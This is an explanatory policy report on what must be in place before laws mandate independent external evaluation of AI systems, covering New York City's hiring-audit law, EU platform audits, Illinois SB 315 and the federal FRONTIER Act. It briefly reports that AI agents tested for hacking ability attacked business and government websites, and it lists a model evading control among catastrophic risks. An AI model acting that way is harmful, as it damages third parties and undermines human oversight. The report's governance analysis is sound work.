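# Preconditions for Mandating Independent External Evaluation of AI Systems

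## What a mandate is and why its launch has preconditions

Independent external evaluation of artificial intelligence is the examination of an AI system, or of the company that built it, by people outside that company. A mandate is a legal duty on developers to undergo such an evaluation, together with the rules that define it. Until recently developers decided whether to allow evaluation, whom to invite and how much to publish, but some legislatures now want to take that decision away from them. A 2021 New York City law requires yearly outside audits of software used in hiring, though the duty falls on the employers who use it. From 2028, Illinois will require audits of the largest frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models.

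A mandate for external evaluation depends on tests that measure what they are meant to measure and on people competent to run them, and a legislature cannot create either just by passing a law. Conditions like these, which should hold before a mandate's duties begin, are its preconditions. A regime can build many other things while it runs, and much of the disagreement over timing is about which things must come first and which can wait.

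### Terms and actors

An evaluation is any structured examination of an AI system or its developer's practices, by tests, documents, interviews or inspection. An audit is an evaluation that judges whether the system or practices meet a standard, a rule, or a claim the developer has made. For example, a team conducts an evaluation when it spends two weeks trying to get a chatbot to help with a cyberattack and records how often it succeeds. The evaluation becomes an audit if the team also concludes whether the developer kept the success rate below a limit it had promised. A third-party evaluator is anyone outside the developer who does this work, whether a firm, a non-profit, a university group or a government institute, and is called an auditor when the work is an audit.

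Writers in the field use these words differently. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) is a proposal by nearly fifty researchers for regular outside audits of the leading developers. It uses "assessment" as the general term, "verification" for checking one claim, such as how much computing power went into training, and "evaluation" for measuring or analysing the properties of a system or company. In *Facilitate Internal and Independent Evaluations* (2024), the US Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) counted audits as independent evaluations, along with red-teaming, in which outsiders attack a system to find its faults.

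Confusion over these terms matters once they enter a statute. In *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem*, a talk on her team's work at the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a civil-liberties group in Washington, Miranda Bogen warned of the harm that imprecise terms cause between technical and policy people. Her team sorts evaluations by the breadth of the inquiry and the independence of whoever conducts it. The narrowest evaluations, according to CDT (2025), examine one harm against a defined benchmark or requirement, and their findings can trigger a compulsory repair or decide whether a product reaches the market. A legislator who writes only "evaluation" but expects a verdict has therefore left out the criterion for reaching one. NTIA's *Independent Evaluations* makes a related point: evaluations presented as audits need criteria for both the audit and the auditor.

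A mandate requires four parties to deal with one another. One is the developer, which holds the system and nearly all the information about it. The developer needs evaluators who can keep that information confidential and will listen when it points out factual errors. Brundage and colleagues propose giving companies set points in an audit at which to correct errors in a draft. The developer also needs the regulator to provide the criteria before the work starts and to impose the same duty on its rivals. Audits take money and time, so a scheme that covers only willing developers puts the careful ones at a disadvantage.

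An evaluator needs access to the system and an income that continues even if its report is unwelcome. At present the developer often controls both. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes evaluators as having less power than developers and working without uniform rules. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the California legislator behind two new laws on evaluators, complained in Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) that evaluators sign contracts with the companies whose products they examine. Evaluators also have far less money than those companies. Brundage and colleagues fear that auditors will sensibly refuse to audit the riskiest systems, where their work would be most valuable, unless the law gives them a safe harbour, a rule that shields them from liability if they meet stated conditions.

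The regulator writes or approves the criteria, supervises the evaluators and acts on what they find. It relies on evaluators because most governments struggle to hire and keep enough specialists, a main reason Brundage and colleagues want private auditors under public oversight. The regulator also needs voters' support, which it seems to have in California. About three in four residents there said in a spring 2026 Carnegie Endowment survey that government should require testing of advanced models, Jefferson Public Radio reported.

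The public, which here includes customers, investors and insurers, cannot inspect anything for itself. It needs a published result that it can understand and some assurance that a bad one will have consequences. In return it offers trust, which it can withdraw from a whole industry at once. Brundage and colleagues cite the 2008 Chinese milk scandal as the kind of failure that spreads distrust from one company to others for years. Of the four parties, the public perhaps has the most to gain from a strict evaluator, but it is the only one that signs no contract with the evaluator.

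### Four moments in the life of a mandate

People who say that a mandate has "launched" may mean any of four successive events: the legislature passes the law, the duty takes effect, an evaluator completes the first evaluation, or somebody, usually a regulator or a court, acts on a result. Years can separate these events.

New York City's law on hiring software has already passed through most of these moments. The city enacted it in 2021, and enforcement began in July 2023, after the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had written the final rules, as Axios reported in *NYC law promises to regulate AI in hiring, but leaves crucial gaps* (2023). Employers must now obtain a yearly bias audit from a third party and publish the results. The fourth moment is missing because employers need not act on those results, according to the department's own guidance, as reported in the National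 Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use*. An employer that skips the audit risks a fine, but it meets its duty under the audit law even if the audit reveals a wide gap between groups. It may still face consequences under state law. In December 2025 New York State wrote into its human rights law that a practice can be discriminatory by its effect alone, so an employer that keeps using a tool after a bad audit gives evidence to anyone who sues.

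A law can also lose its duties between enactment and taking effect. New York State's LOADinG Act, which covers automated decisions in state government but does not mandate third-party evaluation, began as a bill about transparency and accountability. According to the Manhattan Institute's *New York's LOADinG Act*, legislators enacted those provisions more than once and each time repealed them in private negotiation before they took effect, while protections for public employees' jobs grew. The institute is a free-market think tank that is critical of the job protections, but the sequence of enactment and repeal does not depend on its opinion of them.

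Passing a mandate and putting it into effect each have their own preconditions. Before the vote, legislators have to settle who owes the duty, which risks the evaluation covers, who may write the criteria and who pays. They also need enough acceptance to pass the law and keep it in force. OpenAI, for instance, supports the audits in the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US Congress, without endorsing the whole bill, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. There need not be enough evaluators yet, because a distant start date can draw more into the market. Illinois allowed almost eighteen months between the governor's signature and the start of its audit duty, according to the dates in MINT's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026).

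Once the duty takes effect, a developer that cannot find an eligible evaluator is in breach of the law, so the eligibility criteria, the rules on conflicts of interest and a choice of evaluators must already exist. The first evaluation also requires methods that work on the system in question, secure access to it, and time to use both. To act on a bad result, the regulator needs a planned response, staff to carry it out and a legal power that will survive a challenge. Matthew Scherer, a lawyer at CDT, told Axios that New York City's law was so vague about penalties that employers would probably contest any penalty the city imposed.

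The order in which a mandate's stages occur is a poor guide to the order in which to prepare them. Consequences come last, but the legal text must include the power to impose them from the start. Otherwise, the regulator must ask the legislature for that power after the first bad evaluation result, when the affected companies have the most reason to resist.

### Too early and too late

A mandate launched too early can fail by producing uninformative reports. New York City's rules require a single statistical comparison of how often a tool selects candidates from different groups, and they set no limit on the gap. According to Scherer, the city had also narrowed the law to cover only tools that almost completely replace human judgement. CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) presents the law as a cautionary example whose scope appears too narrow to have changed what employers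 do. The legal scholars Ellen Goodman and Julia Trehu call the worst form of this problem "audit-washing", which means using weak criteria to make a system look better than it is. An uninformative report may be worse than none because a customer or a court can mistake it for assurance.

Unsettled criteria make this outcome likely. Nonnecke (2024) pointed out in *Mandated Third-Party AI Audits are Coming* that the US standards agency NIST had identified more than fifty types of bias, and that correcting one can produce another. An audit for "bias" therefore means little until someone specifies which types it covers. She expected the standards to take years.

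Mandating evaluation too early can also create queues. *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, an opinion column by the pseudonymous writer amuse, imagines a market in which only three firms qualify to inspect and every appointment takes nine months, so the shortage has the same effect as a ban. The figures are invented and the author distrusts regulation, but the mechanism is sound. If developers can't release a model without a report, a shortage of evaluators limits releases even though legislators never voted for such a limit. Evaluators can easily relieve that pressure by doing less. Brundage and colleagues want demand for audits to make the market grow, but they warn that impossible requirements encourage corner-cutting.

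Scarcity also leads to captured evaluators, whose judgement favours the companies they examine. When the European Union prepared yearly independent audits for very large online platforms, the Mozilla Foundation told the European Commission that few organisations were ready for work on that scale and that many of the likely auditors had ties to the industry. NTIA concluded in 2024 that strict independence rules shrink the supply of auditors, and that loosening them enlarges the supply but somewhat weakens the audits. A regulator that launches a mandate before the supply has grown will face pressure to choose the looser rules. Besides money, the hope of being invited back may also influence an evaluator. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, criticises the minimum conditions drawn up by the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group, for not addressing this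 incentive.

Delaying a mandate leaves harm unchecked. Brundage and colleagues recall that the United States made approval of new medicines compulsory only after a sulfanilamide preparation killed more than a hundred people in 1937. Jefferson Public Radio reported that in 2026 AI agents being tested for their hacking ability attacked business and government websites, and that the heads of leading companies afterwards committed to outside audits.

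Delaying a mandate also narrows the options for a later one. Brundage and colleagues observe that early habits of access and disclosure shape what later regulation can realistically demand. The present habits suit developers. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) starts from the complaint that safety claims still rest on tests that companies run themselves or buy from evaluators they choose. After a few more years of this, the next legislature would have to dislodge a settled industry practice. Waiting also may not produce a supply of evaluators, because students and firms need to see paying work before they train for it.

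A mandate that begins with too few evaluators can recover as demand brings in more, provided that the first duties are small enough for the people available. A mandate that begins without a criterion, or without any response to a bad result, does not tend to recover, because developers get their reports, evaluators get their fees, and neither has a reason to ask for stricter requirements.

### Published lists of what must be in place

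Several bodies have listed what outside evaluation needs. The oldest of the main lists is NTIA's *AI System Evaluations* (2024), published in March after a public consultation. It made the scope and use of audits depend on the level of risk, the sector, the maturity of the methods and the resources available. Respondents to the consultation disagreed over whether independent audits were possible before the criteria were agreed. One of them, the software company Databricks, thought the field too immature for compulsory audits. NTIA still recommended compulsory audits for designated high-risk systems, where agencies had the authority, and asked government to help increase the supply of evaluators.

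Brundage and colleagues name four challenges: keeping standards high, so that audits do not become box-ticking; adding auditors quickly without losing quality; strengthening the incentives to adopt auditing; and making the most demanding audits technically possible. At the highest level of their scale, an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company, which nobody can yet do. Their list is meant for a market where auditing is partly voluntary, and they do not recommend a particular statute. Some of them also work for organisations that would carry out the audits, which gives them both practical knowledge of auditing and an interest in seeing more of it.

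The most recent list is CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, which sets out eight factors that outside assessment needs in order to be effective. A companion piece, CDT's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), links the subject to open technical problems as well as to the design of the rules. Bogen, who co-wrote both, has added that outside testers cannot change a company's behaviour without other tools, as Broadband Breakfast reported in *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026).

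Much of this material fits under four headings: a clear mandate, acceptance by those it binds, credible commitments, and resources. A commitment is a promise or threat, and it is credible when others believe it because whoever made it will have reason, or be bound, to carry it out. In the table, CDT's column lists the dangers it has named, each of which implies a requirement. The last two rows cover what does not fit under the four headings.

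| Precondition | CDT, 2026 (dangers) | NTIA, 2024 | Brundage and colleagues, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear mandate | Scope that misses the most consequential risks | Guidance to accompany any audit duty; use of recognised standards | Meaningful standards to audit against, of which current law has few |
| Acceptance | Little agreement on the key risks | Respondents split over compulsion | Incentives through insurance and government purchasing |
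| Credible commitments | Testing without the tools to change behaviour | Disclosure that feeds into accountability | An overseer that can revoke an auditor's accreditation |
| Resources | "Regulatory moats", or burdens that favour established firms | Trained auditors, datasets, computing power | More auditors, at no loss of quality |
| *Methods* | Evaluations that do not measure what they should | Mature and replicable methods | Technical readiness for the most demanding audits |
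| *Independence* | Capture by industry | A professional standard, weighed against supply | Financial disclosure, cooling-off periods, other ways to pay |

Methods are a separate precondition from resources because money can fund research but cannot ensure that it produces a valid test by a statutory deadline. Independence also needs to be treated separately from acceptance, since the two conflict. Developers will more readily accept evaluators whom they choose and pay. Brundage and colleagues do not list independence among their four challenges, but it is one of the eight principles on which they base their proposal.

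Shorter lists show the same pattern. The *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* from DSIT, the British government's technology department, groups the market's difficulties under quality, skills, access to information and innovation. The Federation of American Scientists bases its proposal on accreditation, funding and independence. Fathom is a non-profit that campaigns for independent verification organisations, which are private evaluators that a government licenses or designates. For *What makes a country ready to govern AI?* (2026), it commissioned more than fifty interviews in Australia, Brussels, Canada, France, Singapore and the United Kingdom, and concluded that readiness follows a pattern regular enough to compare across these places.

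The row on credible commitments is the least detailed. Brundage and colleagues specify sanctions only for auditors who do bad work, and they leave legislators to decide what should happen to a developer that fails an honest audit.

### How other fields write such lists

Bank supervision has had a formal list of preconditions for years. The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and bank supervisors from many countries that sets common standards, first published its Core Principles in 1997 and has updated them three times. Authorities now use 29 principles to judge their own systems, according to the Financial Stability Institute's *Core principles for effective banking supervision* (2024). The Core Principles include a separate chapter, the Basel Committee's *Preconditions for effective banking supervision* (2024), on the surrounding conditions that supervision needs. The 2012 edition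 named six, including sound economic policy, arrangements for handling failing banks, and a "public infrastructure" of working courts, accounting rules and independent external auditors.

The Basel preconditions have a separate chapter because a bank supervisor controls few of them. It can improve its own inspections but cannot reform the courts, and a fair judgement of its work has to keep the two apart. An AI regulator is in much the same position. It writes its own rules but depends on a market for evaluators and a science of testing that it can influence only slowly. The comparison is limited, because a country with weak courts still supervises its banks and expects less of the result. The Basel preconditions therefore affect how well supervision works but do not determine when it should begin.

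Political scientists reached similar lists by studying public programmes that had disappointed the people who designed them. Paul Sabatier and Daniel Mazmanian, writing around 1980, asked for clear objectives, a sound theory of how the measure would achieve them, a legal structure that gives officials the powers and money they need, committed and skilful officials, and continuing support from interest groups and legislators. Brian Hogwood and Lewis Gunn, in *Policy Analysis for the Real World* (1984), set out ten preconditions for "perfect implementation", including adequate time, agreement on objectives and little dependence on outside bodies. They thought perfection was unattainable and offered the list as a way to find where a programme would run into trouble. A mandate for third-party evaluation depends on outside bodies by design, since it works only through evaluators and developers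 whom the regulator does not employ. Later scholars objected that such lists view policy from the top and overlook how the people who carry it out change it as they go. The objection applies with some force to auditors, who must turn a phrase like "acceptable risk" into a procedure.

### Where mandates stand in December 2026

| Instrument | Status | Moment reached | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City law on hiring software | Enacted 2021; enforced since July 2023 | Duty in effect; no duty to act on a bad result | Axios; National Law Review |
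| Illinois SB 315 | Signed 6 July 2026; audits from 1 January 2028 | Law passed | MINT |
| California laws on evaluator standards and a registry | Signed September 2026; expert advice on embedded evaluators due in November | Rules for evaluators passed | Jefferson Public Radio |
| FRONTIER Act (US) | Bill in Congress | None | CBS News |
| White House document signed by six companies | Signed September 2026; voluntary | None | NPR |
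| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Signatories must give qualified independent evaluators adequate access | Commitment by signatories | MINT |
| International joint statement for independent evaluation | Support from nearly 30 countries | None | Jefferson Public Radio |

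## Defining what must be evaluated, and against what

A mandate is clear enough to launch when two competent auditors with the same evidence would reach the same conclusion and a developer could know beforehand what would fail. The first condition does not guarantee the second, since two auditors who share a private checklist may agree every time while the developer has no idea what is on it. Auditors will sometimes disagree however well the mandate is drafted, as judges do, but drafters can at least remove disagreement caused by unclear wording.

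The drafter of a mandate has to decide whom the duty covers, what the auditor examines, what the criterion is, what question the auditor must answer, who reads the report and who settles disputes. It is best to decide these in roughly that order, since nobody can choose a sensible criterion before knowing what the auditor will examine.

### Whom the duty covers and what the auditor examines

A law can define the companies it covers by size, by name or by what they do. Size is the easiest to apply. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires audits of developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and, with their affiliates, took in more than $500 million in the previous year. A company can check both figures in its own records. But neither figure measures danger, so the requirement doesn't cover a capable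 model trained with less computing power.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) keeps the computing threshold and adds thresholds for revenue and spending. A "large" developer has had more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development costs over three years. A "very large" one has had more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such costs over the same period. Because each category requires both figures, a laboratory that spent $20 billion before selling anything would not need a third-party evaluation, though it would still have to publish reports on its models and report safety incidents. A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, could raise the thresholds but not lower them, even though the official must also consider advances in algorithmic efficiency, which are normally a reason to lower a computing threshold.

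Naming the companies removes doubt about which ones must be evaluated. Under the Digital Services Act, the European Commission designates each online platform and search engine that must be audited, once its users in the EU pass 45 million a month. This requires a separate official decision for every company, and the company can challenge it in court. A definition by activity, such as "uses software to screen job applicants", also covers small companies that do risky things. But somebody has to judge whether the activity is taking place, and New York City left that judgement to the employers.

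The auditor may examine a model, a deployed system or a whole company. A model is stable, so an evaluator can repeat a test a month later and compare the results. But users encounter the model in a product with filters, tools and settings, so examining the product comes closer to where harm would occur. The product also changes more often and may differ between customers. Although a well-run company can still release a dangerous model, examining the company covers matters that product tests cannot, such as how well it protects unreleased models from theft, what its own staff do with them, and who has the authority to stop a release.

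Both American texts are mainly about evaluating the company. The Illinois act gives the auditor a right to "materials" reasonably necessary for the audit, but it does not require anyone to test a model. The federal bill adds access to personnel and systems. It also requires would-be verifiers to propose the benchmarks and metrics they will use, so some testing is evidently expected.

### The criterion and the question

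A legislature can write the criterion itself, for example by setting a maximum gap between the rates at which a tool selects men and women. Everyone then knows what counts as failing, but the legislature has to know the right number, and few tests for the gravest risks of frontier models are mature enough to provide one.

A mandate can instead hold developers to their own published promises. This doesn't require settled science, suits companies that work in different ways, and gives developers fair notice, since they wrote the promises. But it also lets them choose the standard they are judged by. The remaining option is an open standard such as "adequate" or "reasonable", which still applies when a developer has promised little or a danger was unforeseen, but leaves the auditor to decide most of what it requires.

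The question an auditor must answer needs to be drafted separately. An auditor can measure something, check compliance with a text, or judge whether a company's precautions are good enough. Measurement is cheap and hard to dispute, but leaves the reader to interpret the result. A compliance check establishes whether the company followed the rules, but not whether the rules are any good. Most of the public probably imagines an audit as a judgement of adequacy, which is the hardest of the three to make consistent.

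### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City's mandate specifies an exact formula for measurement, but it does not clearly define what must be evaluated or against what. Local Law 144 of 2021 applies to automated employment decision tools. *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's guidance for employers, defines such a tool as one that uses machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI, helps an employer make employment decisions, and "substantially assists or replaces" human discretion. Screening applicants counts as a decision, but searching a bank of résumés or inviting people to apply does not.

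Most of the difficulty lies in "substantially assists". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the three cases that the department's rules recognise: the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached by other means. Two employers can therefore buy the same software and have different duties, depending on how much weight each gives its scores, which only the employer knows. The vendor that built the tool and holds most of the data about it has no duty under the law.

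For a tool within the definition, an independent auditor calculates each group's selection rate, which is the share of its applicants that the tool selected, and divides it by the rate for the most selected group. The result is the impact ratio. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which 100 men and 100 women apply and the tool advances 50 men and 40 women. The selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, so the women's impact ratio is 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. For tools that give scores, the auditor counts the people in each group who scored above the median. The auditor repeats the calculation for sex, for race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. Federal agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum. Strictly speaking, the city's "bias audit"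 is an evaluation rather than an audit, because it produces a number and nobody has to judge whether that number is acceptable.

In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) tried to find out how many employers complied. In October and November 2023, a few months after enforcement began, 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites of 391 employers as a job seeker would, spending up to thirty minutes on each. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices telling applicants about a tool. Of the 267 employers then advertising jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit.

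The five per cent figure cannot establish widespread disobedience, because an employer with no audit on its website may use no such tool, may have decided that its tool falls outside the definition, may still be looking for an auditor, or may have an audit that it prefers to keep private. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which an outsider can count the employers who comply but not those who break the law. When they wrote to the employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said that the law did not apply to them. One employer in the study had posted an audit with a long disclaimer that its tool was not covered. The sample leaned towards employers that hire Cornell graduates, so the percentage may differ elsewhere in the labour market, but even with a better sample, an outsider would not know how many employers the law covers.

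The published results were also suspiciously good. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the reports fell below 0.8. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, would fall below that threshold, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then did not post it. These clients had reason not to, because a posted ratio can help someone sue for discrimination and no safe harbour protects employers that publish.

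Gerchick and colleagues later collected every audit they could find up to early November 2024, for a total of 116 audits by 11 auditors. The sample provides rare direct evidence of whether auditors interpret the same formula in the same way. Under the city's definition, no impact ratio can exceed 1, because the denominator is always the rate for the most selected group. Yet 54% of the audits contained at least one ratio above 1, mostly because auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparator.

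The choice of which groups to include can decide the result. Suppose a tool selects 500 of 1,000 applicants from group A, 400 of 1,000 from group B and 12 of 20 from group C. The city allows auditors to leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data. An auditor who leaves out C divides B's selection rate of 0.4 by A's rate of 0.5 and reports a ratio of 0.8. An auditor who includes C divides B's rate by C's rate of 0.6 and reports 0.67. Both auditors have the same evidence, but only the second ratio is low enough to worry a lawyer.

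Missing data also makes the ratios less certain. In 83% of the audits, some applicants' race or sex was unknown. Gerchick and colleagues estimated the possible effect by assuming that all the unknown applicants belonged to one group. If *s* members of a group were selected out of *n*, and *x* applicants are unknown, the group's true selection rate lies between *s*/(*n* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*)/(*n* + *x*). In the earlier example, 20 applicants of unknown sex would put the women's rate anywhere from 40/120 to 60/120, and their impact ratio between 0.67 and 1. Across the audits that disclosed the necessary numbers, 70% of ratios could have been below 0.8. The assumption is extreme, as they acknowledge. When they instead distributed the unknown applicants in proportion to the known ones, the share fell to 28%.

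The State Comptroller, who audits public bodies in New York, reviewed the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective" in a December 2025 report. The department had found one problem in the postings of 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations among the same companies. According to Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, these concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and the way companies had posted the results. The Comptroller blamed the difference mainly on officials who had not used their own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office, so the difference is weaker evidence that the law is unclear than the disagreement over comparators is. The 32 companies came from researchers' lists of employers that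 had published audits, so the sample excluded employers that had posted nothing.

Complaints were supposed to reveal such employers, but 75% of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline went to the wrong place. The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it lacked resources. Timko and Schmidt report that it accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. The recommendations it declined included one to look for violations without waiting for a complaint. Timko and Schmidt's firm, DCI Consulting, sells these audits and produced about a fifth of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected.

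The department has since become more active in general. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's warning to clients, describes more money, more staff and a commissioner who had worked in enforcement at the Federal Trade Commission. Officials can correct bad arithmetic and missing web pages, but they will find it harder to prove how much weight a hiring manager gave to a score.

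### A wider criterion: the EU's platform audits

The European Union gave auditors of online platforms far more to judge. Article 37 of the Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms and search engines to pay for an independent audit at least once a year, and the first reports appeared in late 2024. The auditor checks whether the platform has met its duties under the act and any commitments it has made under voluntary codes, then gives an opinion that is positive, positive with comments, or negative.

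Compliance with some of these duties is a nearly factual question, such as whether a platform has a contact point for users. Article 35, by contrast, requires "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against systemic risks, including harm to elections and fundamental rights, and the act does not specify how large a reduction in risk counts as effective. One auditor could ask whether the platform had a documented process for choosing its measures, while another could ask whether the measures changed what users saw. They might reach opposite opinions of the same platform without either having made a mistake.

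The act does allow auditors to give no opinion on something they cannot examine or judge, provided they explain why in the report. The regulator can use these explanations to identify clauses that need work. Requiring a verdict on every point would hide the unclear clauses.

### Compliance or adequacy: Illinois and the FRONTIER Act

The two American texts on frontier developers share much of their vocabulary but differ in what the auditor has to find out. Both concern catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with weapons such as biological or nuclear ones, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

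The yearly audit in Illinois evaluates whether the developer has "substantially complied" with one section of the act. That section requires a large developer to write, publish and follow a safety framework, a document describing how it handles ten subjects, including the thresholds at which it considers a model dangerous, the safeguards it then applies, and the risks of using its models internally. The developer must also publish a report with each new model and send the state regular summaries of risks from internal use. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) treats the audit as a significant step beyond the laws of California and New York.

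A developer could write a framework that treats a model as dangerous only if it can design a new pathogen entirely unaided. If no model met that threshold, the developer could follow its framework exactly and publish everything on time without adding any safeguards. An auditor would probably have to report substantial compliance, because the act requires the framework to describe how the developer sets its thresholds but doesn't specify what they should be.

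Compliance audits also reward vague promises. A promise to test a model "regularly" rather than every two months is almost impossible to break. A developer can also rewrite an inconvenient promise, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

The Illinois auditor may have a broader remit, because the same section also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. A developer could therefore follow its framework fully and still breach the section by calling its safeguards strong when its own tests suggest otherwise. It is uncertain whether auditors will look for this. Under the text, an auditor could defensibly check only documents and dates, or could also compare public statements with internal test results.

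The FRONTIER Act contains both kinds of question. Its sponsors include Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* listed it in September 2026 as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Large developers would undergo a yearly compliance audit much like Illinois's, though it would cover only the framework, not the other duties in the same section. The bill reduces the problem of weak promises by directing the Under Secretary to set minimum requirements for frameworks within 180 days of enactment.

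Very large developers would also have to retain a licensed independent verification organisation (IVO) to assess continuously whether their framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards are adequate to achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The developer with the absurd pathogen threshold should fail this assessment.

The bill's definition of "acceptable" is the problem. Mitigation is acceptable if it ensures that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. Suppose two verifiers agree that a model will bring $5 billion a year in benefits and that a catastrophe would cost $100 billion. One estimates a 1% yearly chance of catastrophe, calculates an expected loss of $1 billion a year, and passes the developer. The other estimates 10%, calculates $10 billion, and fails it. These figures are invented, but estimates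 of rare disasters can easily differ by a factor of ten, and the bill contains no rule for choosing between them.

Even with agreement on the probability, the definition would set no ceiling on risk. If the benefits were worth $200 billion a year, the same model would pass even if the $100 billion catastrophe were certain. The definition also has no rule for whether profits for customers can offset deaths among people who never used the model. A separate power would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. Cases between that emergency and an ordinary pass would depend on the verifier's judgment of what is proportionate.

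Judging adequacy can also leave broken promises unreported, since a verifier satisfied with the overall level of risk may see little point in reporting a skipped test. The bill guards against this by requiring a finding on whether the developer follows its framework, in addition to the separate compliance audit. Neither text covers harm that accumulates over many small incidents. Ten thousand frauds costing $200,000 each would do $2 billion of damage, but no single incident would be large enough to count.

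| | Illinois act | FRONTIER Act: compliance audit | FRONTIER Act: adequacy assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Revenue over $500 million in a year | "Large" | "Very large" |
| Criterion | One section of the act, including the developer's own framework | The developer's own framework, subject to federal minimum requirements | Benefits outweigh catastrophic risk |
| Frequency | Yearly | Yearly | Ongoing, with a report at least every six months |
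| Who gets the full report | Developer | Developer and Under Secretary | Developer and Under Secretary, at the same time |
| Could two auditors agree? | Yes, where the framework is specific | Yes, where the framework is specific | Unlikely without further rules |
| Could a developer predict failure? | Mostly, since it wrote the framework | Mostly | Only if it knows how its verifier will weigh risks and benefits |

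The federal combination seems the better design, provided that the published report keeps the two findings separate. Establishing that a developer kept its promises takes different evidence from establishing that those promises are good enough, and the two findings deserve different degrees of confidence. A single overall grade would make the weaker finding seem better supported than it is.

### Who reads the report and who settles disputes

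Publishing a report lets customers, researchers and courts use it, and makes it harder for a regulator to ignore. Evaluators can be franker in a confidential report, and can describe a weakness without showing the public how to exploit it. Most drafters therefore want two versions, and must then specify who decides what to leave out of the public one.

New York City requires employers to post audit summaries on their own websites and keeps no central collection. Some employers or auditors posted each new audit at the same web address as the old one, erasing the earlier results. Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours finding and processing the documents, and they recommend, among other things, a duty to file each audit with the regulator.

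In Illinois the developer receives the report, removes what it considers a trade secret or a danger to security, and publishes the rest within 30 days with a summary. State officials receive the redacted copy. They may ask for access to the report, but that access is also subject to redaction. The act exempts unredacted reports in officials' possession from public-records requests, so its drafters presumably expected officials to hold one sometimes. But the act states no procedure for officials to check whether a developer has redacted something important.

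The FRONTIER Act's rules for the adequacy assessment are more careful. The verifier sends its report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time. If the Under Secretary, the federal Attorney General or a participating state attorney general thinks a redaction is too broad, the Under Secretary must review it within 30 days and may read the full text to do so. The bill's rules for the compliance audit are less consistent. One clause gives the Under Secretary an unredacted copy of any publication with redactions, but another gives the Under Secretary access only to a redacted audit report.

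Companies will also dispute whether the law covers them, what the criterion means and whether the auditor got the facts right, and these disputes are harder to settle than those over redaction. Local Law 144 has no formal procedure for contesting an employer's decision that its tool falls outside the law. There is also disagreement about whether the department can investigate without a complaint. Wright and colleagues read the law as giving it no such power, whereas the Comptroller concluded, according to Timko and Schmidt, that it could have opened such investigations and rarely did.

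Illinois leaves these questions to the courts, in cases that only the state's Attorney General may bring. A court's ruling is authoritative but may come years after the audits it would have guided. A regulator can answer sooner and publish its answer, so that the next auditor does not have to guess. The federal bill would give the Under Secretary the power to write minimum requirements for assessments and to order an extra assessment to "reproduce or validate" a verifier's findings. The Under Secretary could use the extra assessment to apply the test of clarity to an actual case.

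A regulator can test the wording of a duty before it takes effect. It can give one volunteer developer's file to two auditors who do not confer, and compare their conclusions. It can also write a dozen short invented cases and ask developers which ones would fail. If the answers differ widely, the text needs more work. The exercise takes a few weeks. If New York City had sent one spreadsheet of applicants to several auditors in early 2023, it would probably have discovered the disagreement over comparators before it began enforcing the law.

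### Fixing the goal and leaving the methods open

Many people who know the technology well distrust this kind of precision. A test written into a statute in 2026 may mean little by 2028, and developers will learn to pass it whether or not their models become safer. Auditors paid to confirm that every item on a checklist is complete have little reason to notice a danger that isn't on it. Andrew Freedman, a co-founder of Fathom, argues that an attempt to write perfect rules and freeze them will fail because AI is hard to measure and changes faster than any law.

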